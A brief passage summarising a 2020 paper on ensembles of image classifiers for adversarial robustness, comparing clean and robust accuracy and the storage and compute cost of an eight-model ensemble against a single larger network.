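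*Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020) reports that combining a strong and a weak model gives better accuracy on unaltered images than a single robust model, with a slight loss of robustness. It also averages eight models trained against small perturbations (ε = 0.22). At ε = 0.5, this ensemble matched the robust accuracy of a single model trained for that ε and was 6.4% more accurate on unaltered images. If all the models are the same size, the ensemble takes eight times the storage and computation of the single model. A single network eight times as large might also have been more accurate, as the double-size network was in Grefenstette and colleagues' experiment.
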